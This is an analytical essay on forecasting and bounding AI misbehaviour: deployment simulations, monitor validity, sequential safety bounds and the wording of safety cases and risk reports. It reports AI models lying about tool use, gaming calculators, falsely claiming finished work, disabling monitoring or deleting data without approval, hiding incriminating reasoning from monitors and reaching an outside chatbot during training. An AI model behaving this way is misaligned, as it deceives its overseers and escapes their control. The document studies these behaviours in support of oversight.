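OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between forecast rates and production rates across 60 category-model pairs. The median error was 1.5×, so a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 answers when the actual rate is 10.

The simulation also predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes that large.

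These percentages are less impressive when small changes are included. For disallowed content, the simulation was right in 20 of all 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The 27 cases are closer to the developer's situation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by 1.5×. Three of the misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where it found no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a direction.

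The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
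| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast came within 5% of the new value. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming that the rate would stay at 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the simulation's errors limits how far developers can rely on the current version of the method.

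They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple baseline, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The score depends on the probability each forecast assigned to the observed number of flags, so large errors on common behaviours affect it most. The simulation lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools, and its forecast for calculator hacking made the total worse.

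The comparison also changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected mistakes. A small p-value in the table is evidence that the simulation was more accurate.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes. One fixed a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts that had made the baseline look worse. Another fixed a calculation error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Williams and colleagues caution that the final p-value of 0.047 does not count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

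The simulation was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine. However, choosing the categories that changed most favours the simulation, because the baseline is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in all of them.

The failure against the baseline also helps to interpret the correlation of 0.91. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that preserves this order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and production, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. A correlation across categories is like a correlation across patients, and a new model is like a new treatment, so it is more useful to check how well the simulation predicts the effect of changing the model. The correlation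 between the forecast and actual changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, again on a log scale, is about 0.39, or about 0.73 without calculator hacking.

### Splitting the error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(A → B) be the flagged rate when model A answers conversations recorded with model B. Then

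forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate]

The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations. The second measures the effect of imperfect simulation, because both of its rates come from the same model and the same population of conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10, the second simulation gives 12 and the actual rate is 30. Changed conversations then account for a 1.2× error and imperfect simulation for a 2.5× error, which multiply to the full 3× error. The two effects can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

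Both factors reflect distribution shift, since they compare test conditions with conditions of use. The study is a rare measurement of that part of the gap. Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software that sampled the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT.

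A developer can measure simulation error before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5 and finds a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for other misbehaviour. It then compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that shared errors cancel. The effect of changed conversations is harder to know in advance because measuring it requires conversations with the new model.

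Conversations also change while the model stays the same. In the median category, the flagged rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might reduce the error. Their data cover successive chat models a few months apart, and they warn against assuming the method would still work after a larger change in what a model can do.

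### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that volunteers created in 2023 and 2024 by using older models. The average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

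*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecasts and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were much larger for six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, so the dataset contains few situations in which these failures could arise.

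Sheahan and Carroll also had a judge look for any misaligned behaviour in answers from 15 models by four companies. For 11 of these models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Both rankings are surrogates, and neither was checked against harm. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect common failures, such as hallucination and excessive compliance, rather than the rare, high-stakes misbehaviour that Petri is designed to find.

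### Traffic and events the forecasts miss

Williams and colleagues based their main forecasts only on conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and the coding agent Codex. People who want to hide what they are doing could easily be more common in the excluded traffic, but the study cannot show whether they are.

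The simulation also produces only one answer from the new model per conversation. The earlier answers come from the old model, so the method misses harm that builds up as a user and the new model react to each other. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The method also cannot reliably measure rare failures. OpenAI says that, as tested, it cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimates for the oversampling. Extreme-value forecasts like those in the previous section could also help. Neither approach would reveal a failure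 that arises only in situations the old conversations do not contain.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's answers. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 answers, and almost certainly at least ten times. The search found nothing new, but the conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for its sensitivity is retrospective. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that behaviour was relatively common in GPT-5.1.

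### Agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the original code, the original conversation, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

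The test used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of the extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

A realistic setting also makes it less likely that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In ordinary chat, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test examples. But the advantage was smaller for a later coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,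 and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

In the same simulation, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. Astra therefore had 53% fewer flagged answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 69%, treating the two counts as independent. The reduction was about 57% in tasks where neither model mentioned a test in its reasoning, so stated suspicion of being tested does not explain it.

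A change in the monitor's accuracy could explain part of the measured reduction in serious misbehaviour from Sol to Astra. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30%. Later observation gives some support to a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour over GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. However, both the simulation and the later observation used the monitor to measure misbehaviour.

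### The same judge on both sides

In the chat study, GPT-5 Thinking judged both the simulated and real answers, so the comparison shows how well the simulation predicts what this judge will flag. It is as if the CAST investigators had predicted how many extra heartbeats each drug would leave and confirmed the prediction with heart monitors, without counting deaths.

Suppose 40 in 100,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches a quarter of them without any false flags. It flags 10 per 100,000 in both the simulation and production, so the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is four times as high. False flags can instead make the measured rate too high. The judge flagged 3.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers for self-harm. If it wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 harmless answers, most of those flags would be false.

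Williams and colleagues say OpenAI validated the judges for earlier system cards, and acknowledge the judges may be imperfect. OpenAI also warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. The correction methods described earlier could adjust the rates, but they need human labels for answers the judge did not flag. If the judge misses 5 harmful answers in every 100,000, people would have to read about 20,000 unflagged answers to find one.

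Even perfect labels would not remove all of the specification error. A flag for unsafe advice about self-harm records what the model wrote, not whether the user followed it. Measuring that would require linking conversations to injuries, complaints or other records from outside the chat, which would raise serious privacy problems. None of the deployment-simulation studies does this, so the gap between flagged answers and actual harm remains unmeasured.

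### Monitoring after release

Validation also has to continue from one model to the next, with comparable measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model in April and called the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check the forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. Running the old and new versions of the simulation side by side for one release would have preserved the comparison.

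Monitoring can catch failures that a forecast missed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. The monitor needs validation too. The version that OpenAI tested for GPT-5.5 gave the right severity 97.6% of the time on 21 real internal cases that people had labelled as serious, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each case's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of serious cases at some level of concern, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they could miss new behaviours that the monitor had flagged.

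An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable for ongoing monitoring because it is valid for only one analysis, at a sample size fixed in advance. If a team recalculates it after each of ten equal batches of data, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the intervals will miss the true value, and with unlimited checks a miss is eventually certain. A team that stops as soon as the results look favorable will therefore certify unsafe systems too often.

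### Bounds for continuous checking

One solution treats the test as a series of bets. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use it for a language model that an organisation keeps updating while it is in use. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below the limit α. After each released answer, it multiplies the stake by

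1 − λ(F − α)

F is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each failure by 0.525. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

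Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false certificate. For a system that is always at or above the failure limit, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the hospital stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 1/δ, the average stake cannot exceed its starting value of 1, so the stake can reach 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of cases. This bound holds for any number of checks. With δ = 5%, the hospital can certify the system once the stake reaches 20.

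At this bet size, certification takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 26 more. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs only 59 passes with no failures, but it doesn't let the hospital check the results at any time. Khosravi and Huo's method also tests several confidence thresholds at once to release as many answers as possible. With 15 thresholds, the required stake rises from 20 to about 490, which takes roughly 250 passes in a row.

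A company could use the same idea in reverse, as an alarm for forecasts like OpenAI's. Suppose it tolerated up to 3.4 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, twice the forecast rate. Each flag would triple the stake, each unflagged answer would reduce it by about 0.007%, and the alarm would sound when the stake reached 20. At the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000, that would typically happen after about four flags, or some 11,000 answers. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% across all 20 categories would raise the required stake to 400. The alarm would then sound after about seven flags, or 20,000 answers, still a small fraction of the 700,000 conversations in the study.

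A system can keep its certificate after it stops being safe. The bet tests whether the system has been unsafe at every step, so a system that starts out safe can build up a large stake and then deteriorate. If the failure rate jumped to 10% after 1,000 passes in a row, with the same bets, the stake would take about 500 more answers to fall below 20, and about 50 of those answers would fail. Khosravi and Huo therefore divide time into periods and restart the bets in each one. Their bound on the share of released answers that fail is α plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The bound requires that conditions change only by a limited amount within each period, and that less confident answers are at least as likely to fail as more confident ones.

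Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 640 simulated streams of questions, including 160 with deliberately difficult shifts, and in five experiments where the model kept learning. Of the ten methods they compared directly, only theirs stayed within its bound in every setting without refusing to release answers. The guarantee covers only what the automatic check detects, and they say that harms outside its scope need other safeguards. In the hospital, an answer with the right dose for the wrong diagnosis could pass the check and harm a patient, and the stake would grow as it does after any other pass.

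## Wording a safety claim that rests on a surrogate

The hospital in the previous example can say that few of its released answers fail an automatic check, but not that few of them harm patients. A press release might turn either statement into "95% safe". To prevent that, whoever writes the claim has to say what the number measures and what nobody has checked.

### What a claim should contain

Suppose a company tests its warehouse robot on 600 shifts, and the recorded cost exceeds the limit of 100 on four of them. It could report the result like this:

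> With 95% confidence, robot software 3.2 exceeds a recorded cost of 100 on fewer than 1.5% of eight-hour shifts with experienced staff in our test hall. This assumes the shifts were independent. We have not examined how often the robot injures someone without exceeding that limit, or how the rate would change in a customer's warehouse.

The table lists the eight parts of this claim.

| Part | In this claim | What can happen if the company omits it |
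|---|---|---|
| Event | Recorded cost above 100 | Readers think the figure counts injuries |
| Statistic | Probability per shift | Readers mistake it for an average, or for a yearly figure |
| Limit | 1.5% | Readers have to guess what "low" means |
| Confidence level | 95% | Readers can't tell a limit from a best guess |
| Reference distribution | Eight-hour shifts with experienced staff in the test hall | A customer applies the figure to a busier warehouse |
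| System version | Software 3.2 | A customer applies the figure to a later update |
| Assumptions | Independent shifts | Nobody can check them |
| Parts of the gap | Estimation error bounded; no statistic mismatch, because the team counted violations directly; specification error and distribution shift unexamined | Readers assume that someone examined all four |

The unit of the statistic matters because a low probability per shift can become a high probability per year. A robot that exceeds its limit on 1.5% of shifts and works 250 independent shifts a year has about a 98% chance of exceeding it at least once that year.

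A name such as "GPT-4" does not identify a language model's version. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access point and date, a checksum of the model's weights, the numerical precision and the generation settings. They also ask for the exact system prompt and judge version, because small changes to a prompt can substantially affect safety judgements.

### From an observed rate to harm in use

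Safety claims about the same robot can differ greatly in strength.

| Strength | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | The robot exceeded its cost limit on 4 of 600 test shifts | A complete record of the test |
| Statistical bound under test conditions | With 95% confidence, it does so on fewer than 1.5% of such shifts | Independent shifts from a known population, and a policy and stopping rule fixed in advance |
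| Theorem about the surrogate | Any policy with a mean cost of 50 and a standard deviation of 7 reaches 100 on at most 1.9% of shifts | A proof, and evidence that this robot meets its conditions |
| Harm in use | With 95% confidence, fewer than 2.9% of shifts in customers' warehouses lead to an injury | Evidence about specification error and distribution shift |

To turn an observed rate into a statistical bound, the team has to plan the test before it sees any results. If it tries many policies and reports the best one, or stops when the count looks good, the 1.5% bound no longer holds at 95% confidence.

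A theorem can cover policies that nobody has tested, which is useful while a robot is still learning. To apply it to a particular robot, the team has to show that the robot meets the theorem's conditions, which usually requires a statistical bound on the surrogate. Without such a bound, a simple count is better evidence.

For a claim about harm in use, the company also needs injury records or human labels, and data from customers' warehouses.

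### Adding up the chances of error

A claim about harm usually combines several estimates, any of which could be wrong. The *union bound* limits the chance that at least one of them is:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_k) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_k)

Here each A is the event that one estimate is wrong. The sum counts overlaps more than once, so it can be too high but never too low. The inequality holds even if the errors are related.

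The 2.9% in the table above comes from three steps. The company wants 95% confidence overall, so it allows each step a third of the 5% chance of error. The figures are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Upper limit at 98.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate in the test hall | 4 violations in 600 shifts | 1.8% |
| Increase from the test hall to customers' warehouses | Cost logs from the previous version in both places | 1.0 points |
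| Injuries on shifts without a violation | 20 in 50,000 shifts with the previous version | 0.06% |

Every injury happens on a shift with a violation or on one without, so the probability of an injury is at most 1.8% + 1.0% + 0.06%, or about 2.9%. This limit is loose because it treats every violation as an injury. It also depends on the assumption that the new version resembles the old one in the second and third steps. The 5% chance of error doesn't include the chance that this assumption is false. If the new version had worked 50,000 shifts, the company could count its injuries directly and would not need the surrogate.

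The number of clean trials needed to establish a limit grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of error, so dividing up δ increases the number of trials only slowly. If δ starts at 5%, dividing it by 3 takes 37% more trials, and dividing it by 10 takes 77% more.

### Four overstated claims

The first three claims below are about the warehouse robot, and the fourth is about a chatbot. Like the claim at the start of this section, each rewritten robot claim would also need a sentence about injuries and customers' warehouses.

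**A variance constraint.** The company trained the robot to limit the variance of its cost, and announces:

> Variance-constrained training guarantees that our robot is 98% safe.

A better version would be:

> In the test hall, policy 3.2 reaches a recorded cost of 100 on at most 2.6% of shifts if its mean cost per shift is at most 51 and the standard deviation is at most 8. We are 95% confident that both conditions hold, assuming that shifts are independent and that no shift's cost can exceed 200.

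The company replaces "safe" with "a recorded cost below 100", because that is all Cantelli's inequality covers. It also describes the finished policy instead of the training, because training under a constraint does not ensure that the policy satisfies it. In two of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, all 60 policies trained under the Cantelli constraint failed it.

The original 98% came from treating the measured mean of 50 and standard deviation of 7 as exact, which gives a limit of 1.9%. The new version uses upper confidence limits of 51 and 8, which raise it to 2.6%. Each confidence limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so by the union bound both hold with at least 95% confidence. The new version also replaces "guarantees" with "if", since the inequality supports no conclusion about a policy that fails the conditions. It includes a maximum cost because a rare, enormous cost could otherwise raise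 the true mean and standard deviation without appearing in the test.

**A CVaR constraint.** The company has limited the average cost of the worst 2% of shifts to 100, and writes:

> Even on its worst 2% of shifts, our robot stays within its cost limit.

It should write:

> In the test hall, the worst 2% of policy 3.2's shifts have an average cost of at most 100, with 95% confidence. The policy therefore exceeds 100 on at most 2% of shifts. We assume independent shifts and a maximum cost of 200, and we fixed the threshold in our calculation before the test.

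The original wording presents an average as a maximum. If half of the worst 2% of shifts have a cost of 60 and half have a cost of 140, their average is 100, but the robot exceeds its limit on 1% of all shifts. The new version adds a confidence level because CVaR estimates from samples tend to be too low, and its last sentence states what the confidence calculation requires. It specifies whole shifts because a limit on the worst 2% of seconds would not give the same result. It keeps the average of 100 alongside the probability in case higher costs mean worse injuries.

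**An occupancy penalty.** The company penalised the robot during training for visiting different states and actions from a trusted policy. It claims:

> Our robot stays close to a trusted policy, so it is just as safe.

With no discounting, the occupancy measure is the share of time spent in each state and action. If these shares differ by at most η for every set of states and actions, and the cost per second is between 0 and 1, the average cost per second also differs by at most η. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so the average cost of a shift differs by at most 28,800η. The company could therefore write:

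> We estimate that, in the test hall, policy 3.2 and the trusted policy differ by at most 0.1 percentage points in the share of time they spend in any set of states and actions. The cost per second is never above 1. If the estimate is correct and the trusted policy averages a cost of 10 per shift, policy 3.2 averages at most 38.8 and reaches 100 on at most 38.8% of shifts. We have no confidence level for the estimated difference.

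The company now reports a distance measured after training, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. It replaces "just as safe" with an upper bound on the probability of a violation, derived from Markov's inequality. This bound is weak even though the two policies are very close. Two policies with identical occupancy measures can still have different violation probabilities, as in the example of the coin-tossing robots. The company also reports the trusted policy's average cost, because being close to a dangerous policy would not show that the new policy is safe.

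The last sentence is necessary because such distances are hard to measure. One method trains a classifier to tell the two policies' data apart, but a poor classifier makes the distance look too small. The company would do better to count violations.

**A clean benchmark run.** A chatbot gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, and its developer writes:

> Our model has a 0% probability of giving a harmful answer.

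The evidence supports this:

> Model 5.1 answered each of the benchmark's 1,000 prompts once at standard settings, and our judge labelled none of the answers harmful. If the prompts were a random sample of some population of requests, and the judge missed no harmful answers, the failure rate in that population would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. We have not estimated the failure rate for our users.

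The reworded claim gives a count because the percentage hid the size of the test. It includes the model version, settings and judge because changing any of them could change the count. The 0.3% comes from the rule of three and would double if the judge missed half of the harmful answers. An "if" precedes this figure because benchmark designers usually write or select their prompts instead of drawing them at random. When prompts are written or selected, the test supports only the first sentence of the claim.

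### How benchmark designers describe their results

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 AI safety benchmarks shows how rarely designers supply what a stronger claim would need.

| Finding | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer | 198 (94%) |
| Test on fixed, predefined data | 186 (89%) |
| Cover only known, predefined risks | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or only on pass–fail proportions | 166 (79%) |
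| Use isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 (68%) |
| Ground definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| Document their blind spots explicitly | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Justify those levels on principled grounds | 14 (7%) |

Nearly all benchmark designers mention uncertainty, but few report enough for a reader to estimate it. AIR 2024 is one of the better benchmarks. It takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and its designers checked the judge against human judgments, but it still reports an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval.

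Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the chain of proxies that leads from an idea of harm to prompts and then to a score. Each step can lose information. For example, prompts that share the label "violent wrongdoing" include both operational planning and fictional role-play, which may carry very different risks. Some harmless-looking prompts also produce harmful answers, and a benchmark made up only of harmful requests would miss those answers.

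They advise designers to write "empirical rate", "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of "probability", because "probability" encourages readers to generalise too far. This advice suits most benchmarks, but "probability" is appropriate when a team has sampled at random from a population it can name, as in the deployment simulations described earlier.

Yu and colleagues also suggest combining benchmark scores with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use:

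failure rate in use = Σ (share of requests in category k) × (failure rate in category k)

Researchers have found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their implied deployment risk. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts about fraud and weapons. One chatbot fails on 10% of the fraud prompts and none of the weapons prompts, and another does the reverse, so both have an overall failure rate of 5%. If one real request in 1,000 is about fraud and one in 10,000 is about weapons, the first chatbot gives 100 harmful answers per million requests and the second gives 10. The second could still be more dangerous, because helping someone build a weapon may do far more harm.

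The adjustment assumes that real requests in each category are as difficult as the benchmark's. It is also hard to reconcile with another of their suggestions, to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and add a safety margin. A benchmark rate can be a lower bound only for requests like those in the benchmark. In the example, the benchmark rate is 5%, but the first chatbot's failure rate over all requests is 0.01%.

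### Safety cases and their critics

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it later spread to industries such as aerospace and car-making. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as a way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

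For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that fewer than 0.5% of shifts lead to an injury. The level below would contain a claim about each of the four parts of the gap, with evidence for each claim and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. If the company had no injury records, a reviewer could immediately see that the branch for specification error was empty.

Some safety engineers think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the method it refers to. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers usually build a system first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In older safety-critical industries, a safety case starts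 with the first design decisions and stays in use until the system retires.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. When the evidence is a surrogate, the developer should use that argument to address specification error and distribution shift. Feakins and colleagues add that developers justify safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries. That record doesn't support the practice of developers who don't adopt those industries' methods.

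The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe does have a motive to overlook signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a poor one can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

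OpenAI concedes part of the criticism. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. But OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That would bring the argument into the training stage, which Feakins and colleagues found mostly missing.

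### What developers now require

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

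A safety claim made at one stage of development does not automatically apply at the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Its record of good behaviour in isolation comes from a different reference distribution, so OpenAI requires further tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model. Before release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

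One of the safeguards shows why a safety claim needs to define the event it covers carefully. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In an incident on 20 September, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The 35 seconds would not have included the time taken to notice the problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

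Other rules determine which models a developer must assess and who checks the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law or the EU AI Act, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules for the contents, publication and external review of its regular Risk Reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

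### The wording of a published risk report

Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models are close to safety cases. The main conclusion of Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, is that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned autonomous actions" that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. The 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reaches almost the same conclusion, "Very low but not negligible".

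Several of the eight parts are present. The event is a real harm rather than a benchmark score. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic names the model and describes its use, including heavy internal use for coding and data generation. It also states two beliefs that its conclusion depends on: that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals, and that it is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. But the verdict has no number, time period or confidence level, so two readers could agree with it while having very different risks in mind.

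Because Anthropic stated its assumptions, outsiders could challenge them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly but had weaknesses in its reasoning (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was over the alignment assessment's sensitivity, its ability to detect dangerous goals if they exist. METR describes the assessment as drawing on simulated scenarios and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

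Sensitivity matters here for the same reason a judge's true positive rate does. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and a model without them always passes the assessment. If the assessment would detect such goals 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would detect them only half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 2.6%.

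In another review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there is very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research. That is a judgement about the evidence, and it can be correct even if the risk is very low.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

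The same report revealed a gap in the reference distribution for another safeguard, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. Even an accurate claim about how well the classifiers worked would not have applied to those exchanges.

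Disclosures like this are also the best argument for publishing such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was sceptical at first, praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. His praise assumes the company is not leaving out the worst information. External reviewers with access to unpublished material can partly test that assumption.

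Anthropic could make its verdicts more informative without pretending that they are statistical results. With an invented figure, one might read:

> We judge that there is a less than 0.1% probability that Claude Opus 4.6 contributes substantially to a catastrophe through sabotage in the next 12 months. This is expert judgement, not a statistical bound. It depends on our alignment assessment, whose sensitivity we have not measured.

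A number based on judgement can seem more precise than it is, but it lets reviewers state how far they disagree and see when the number later changes.

A developer can also say in advance what evidence would change its claim. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. The robot company could commit to withdrawing its 1.5% figure if customers' robots recorded 13 or more violations in their first 500 shifts. If the true rate were 1.5% or lower and the shifts were independent, this would happen less than 5% of the time.
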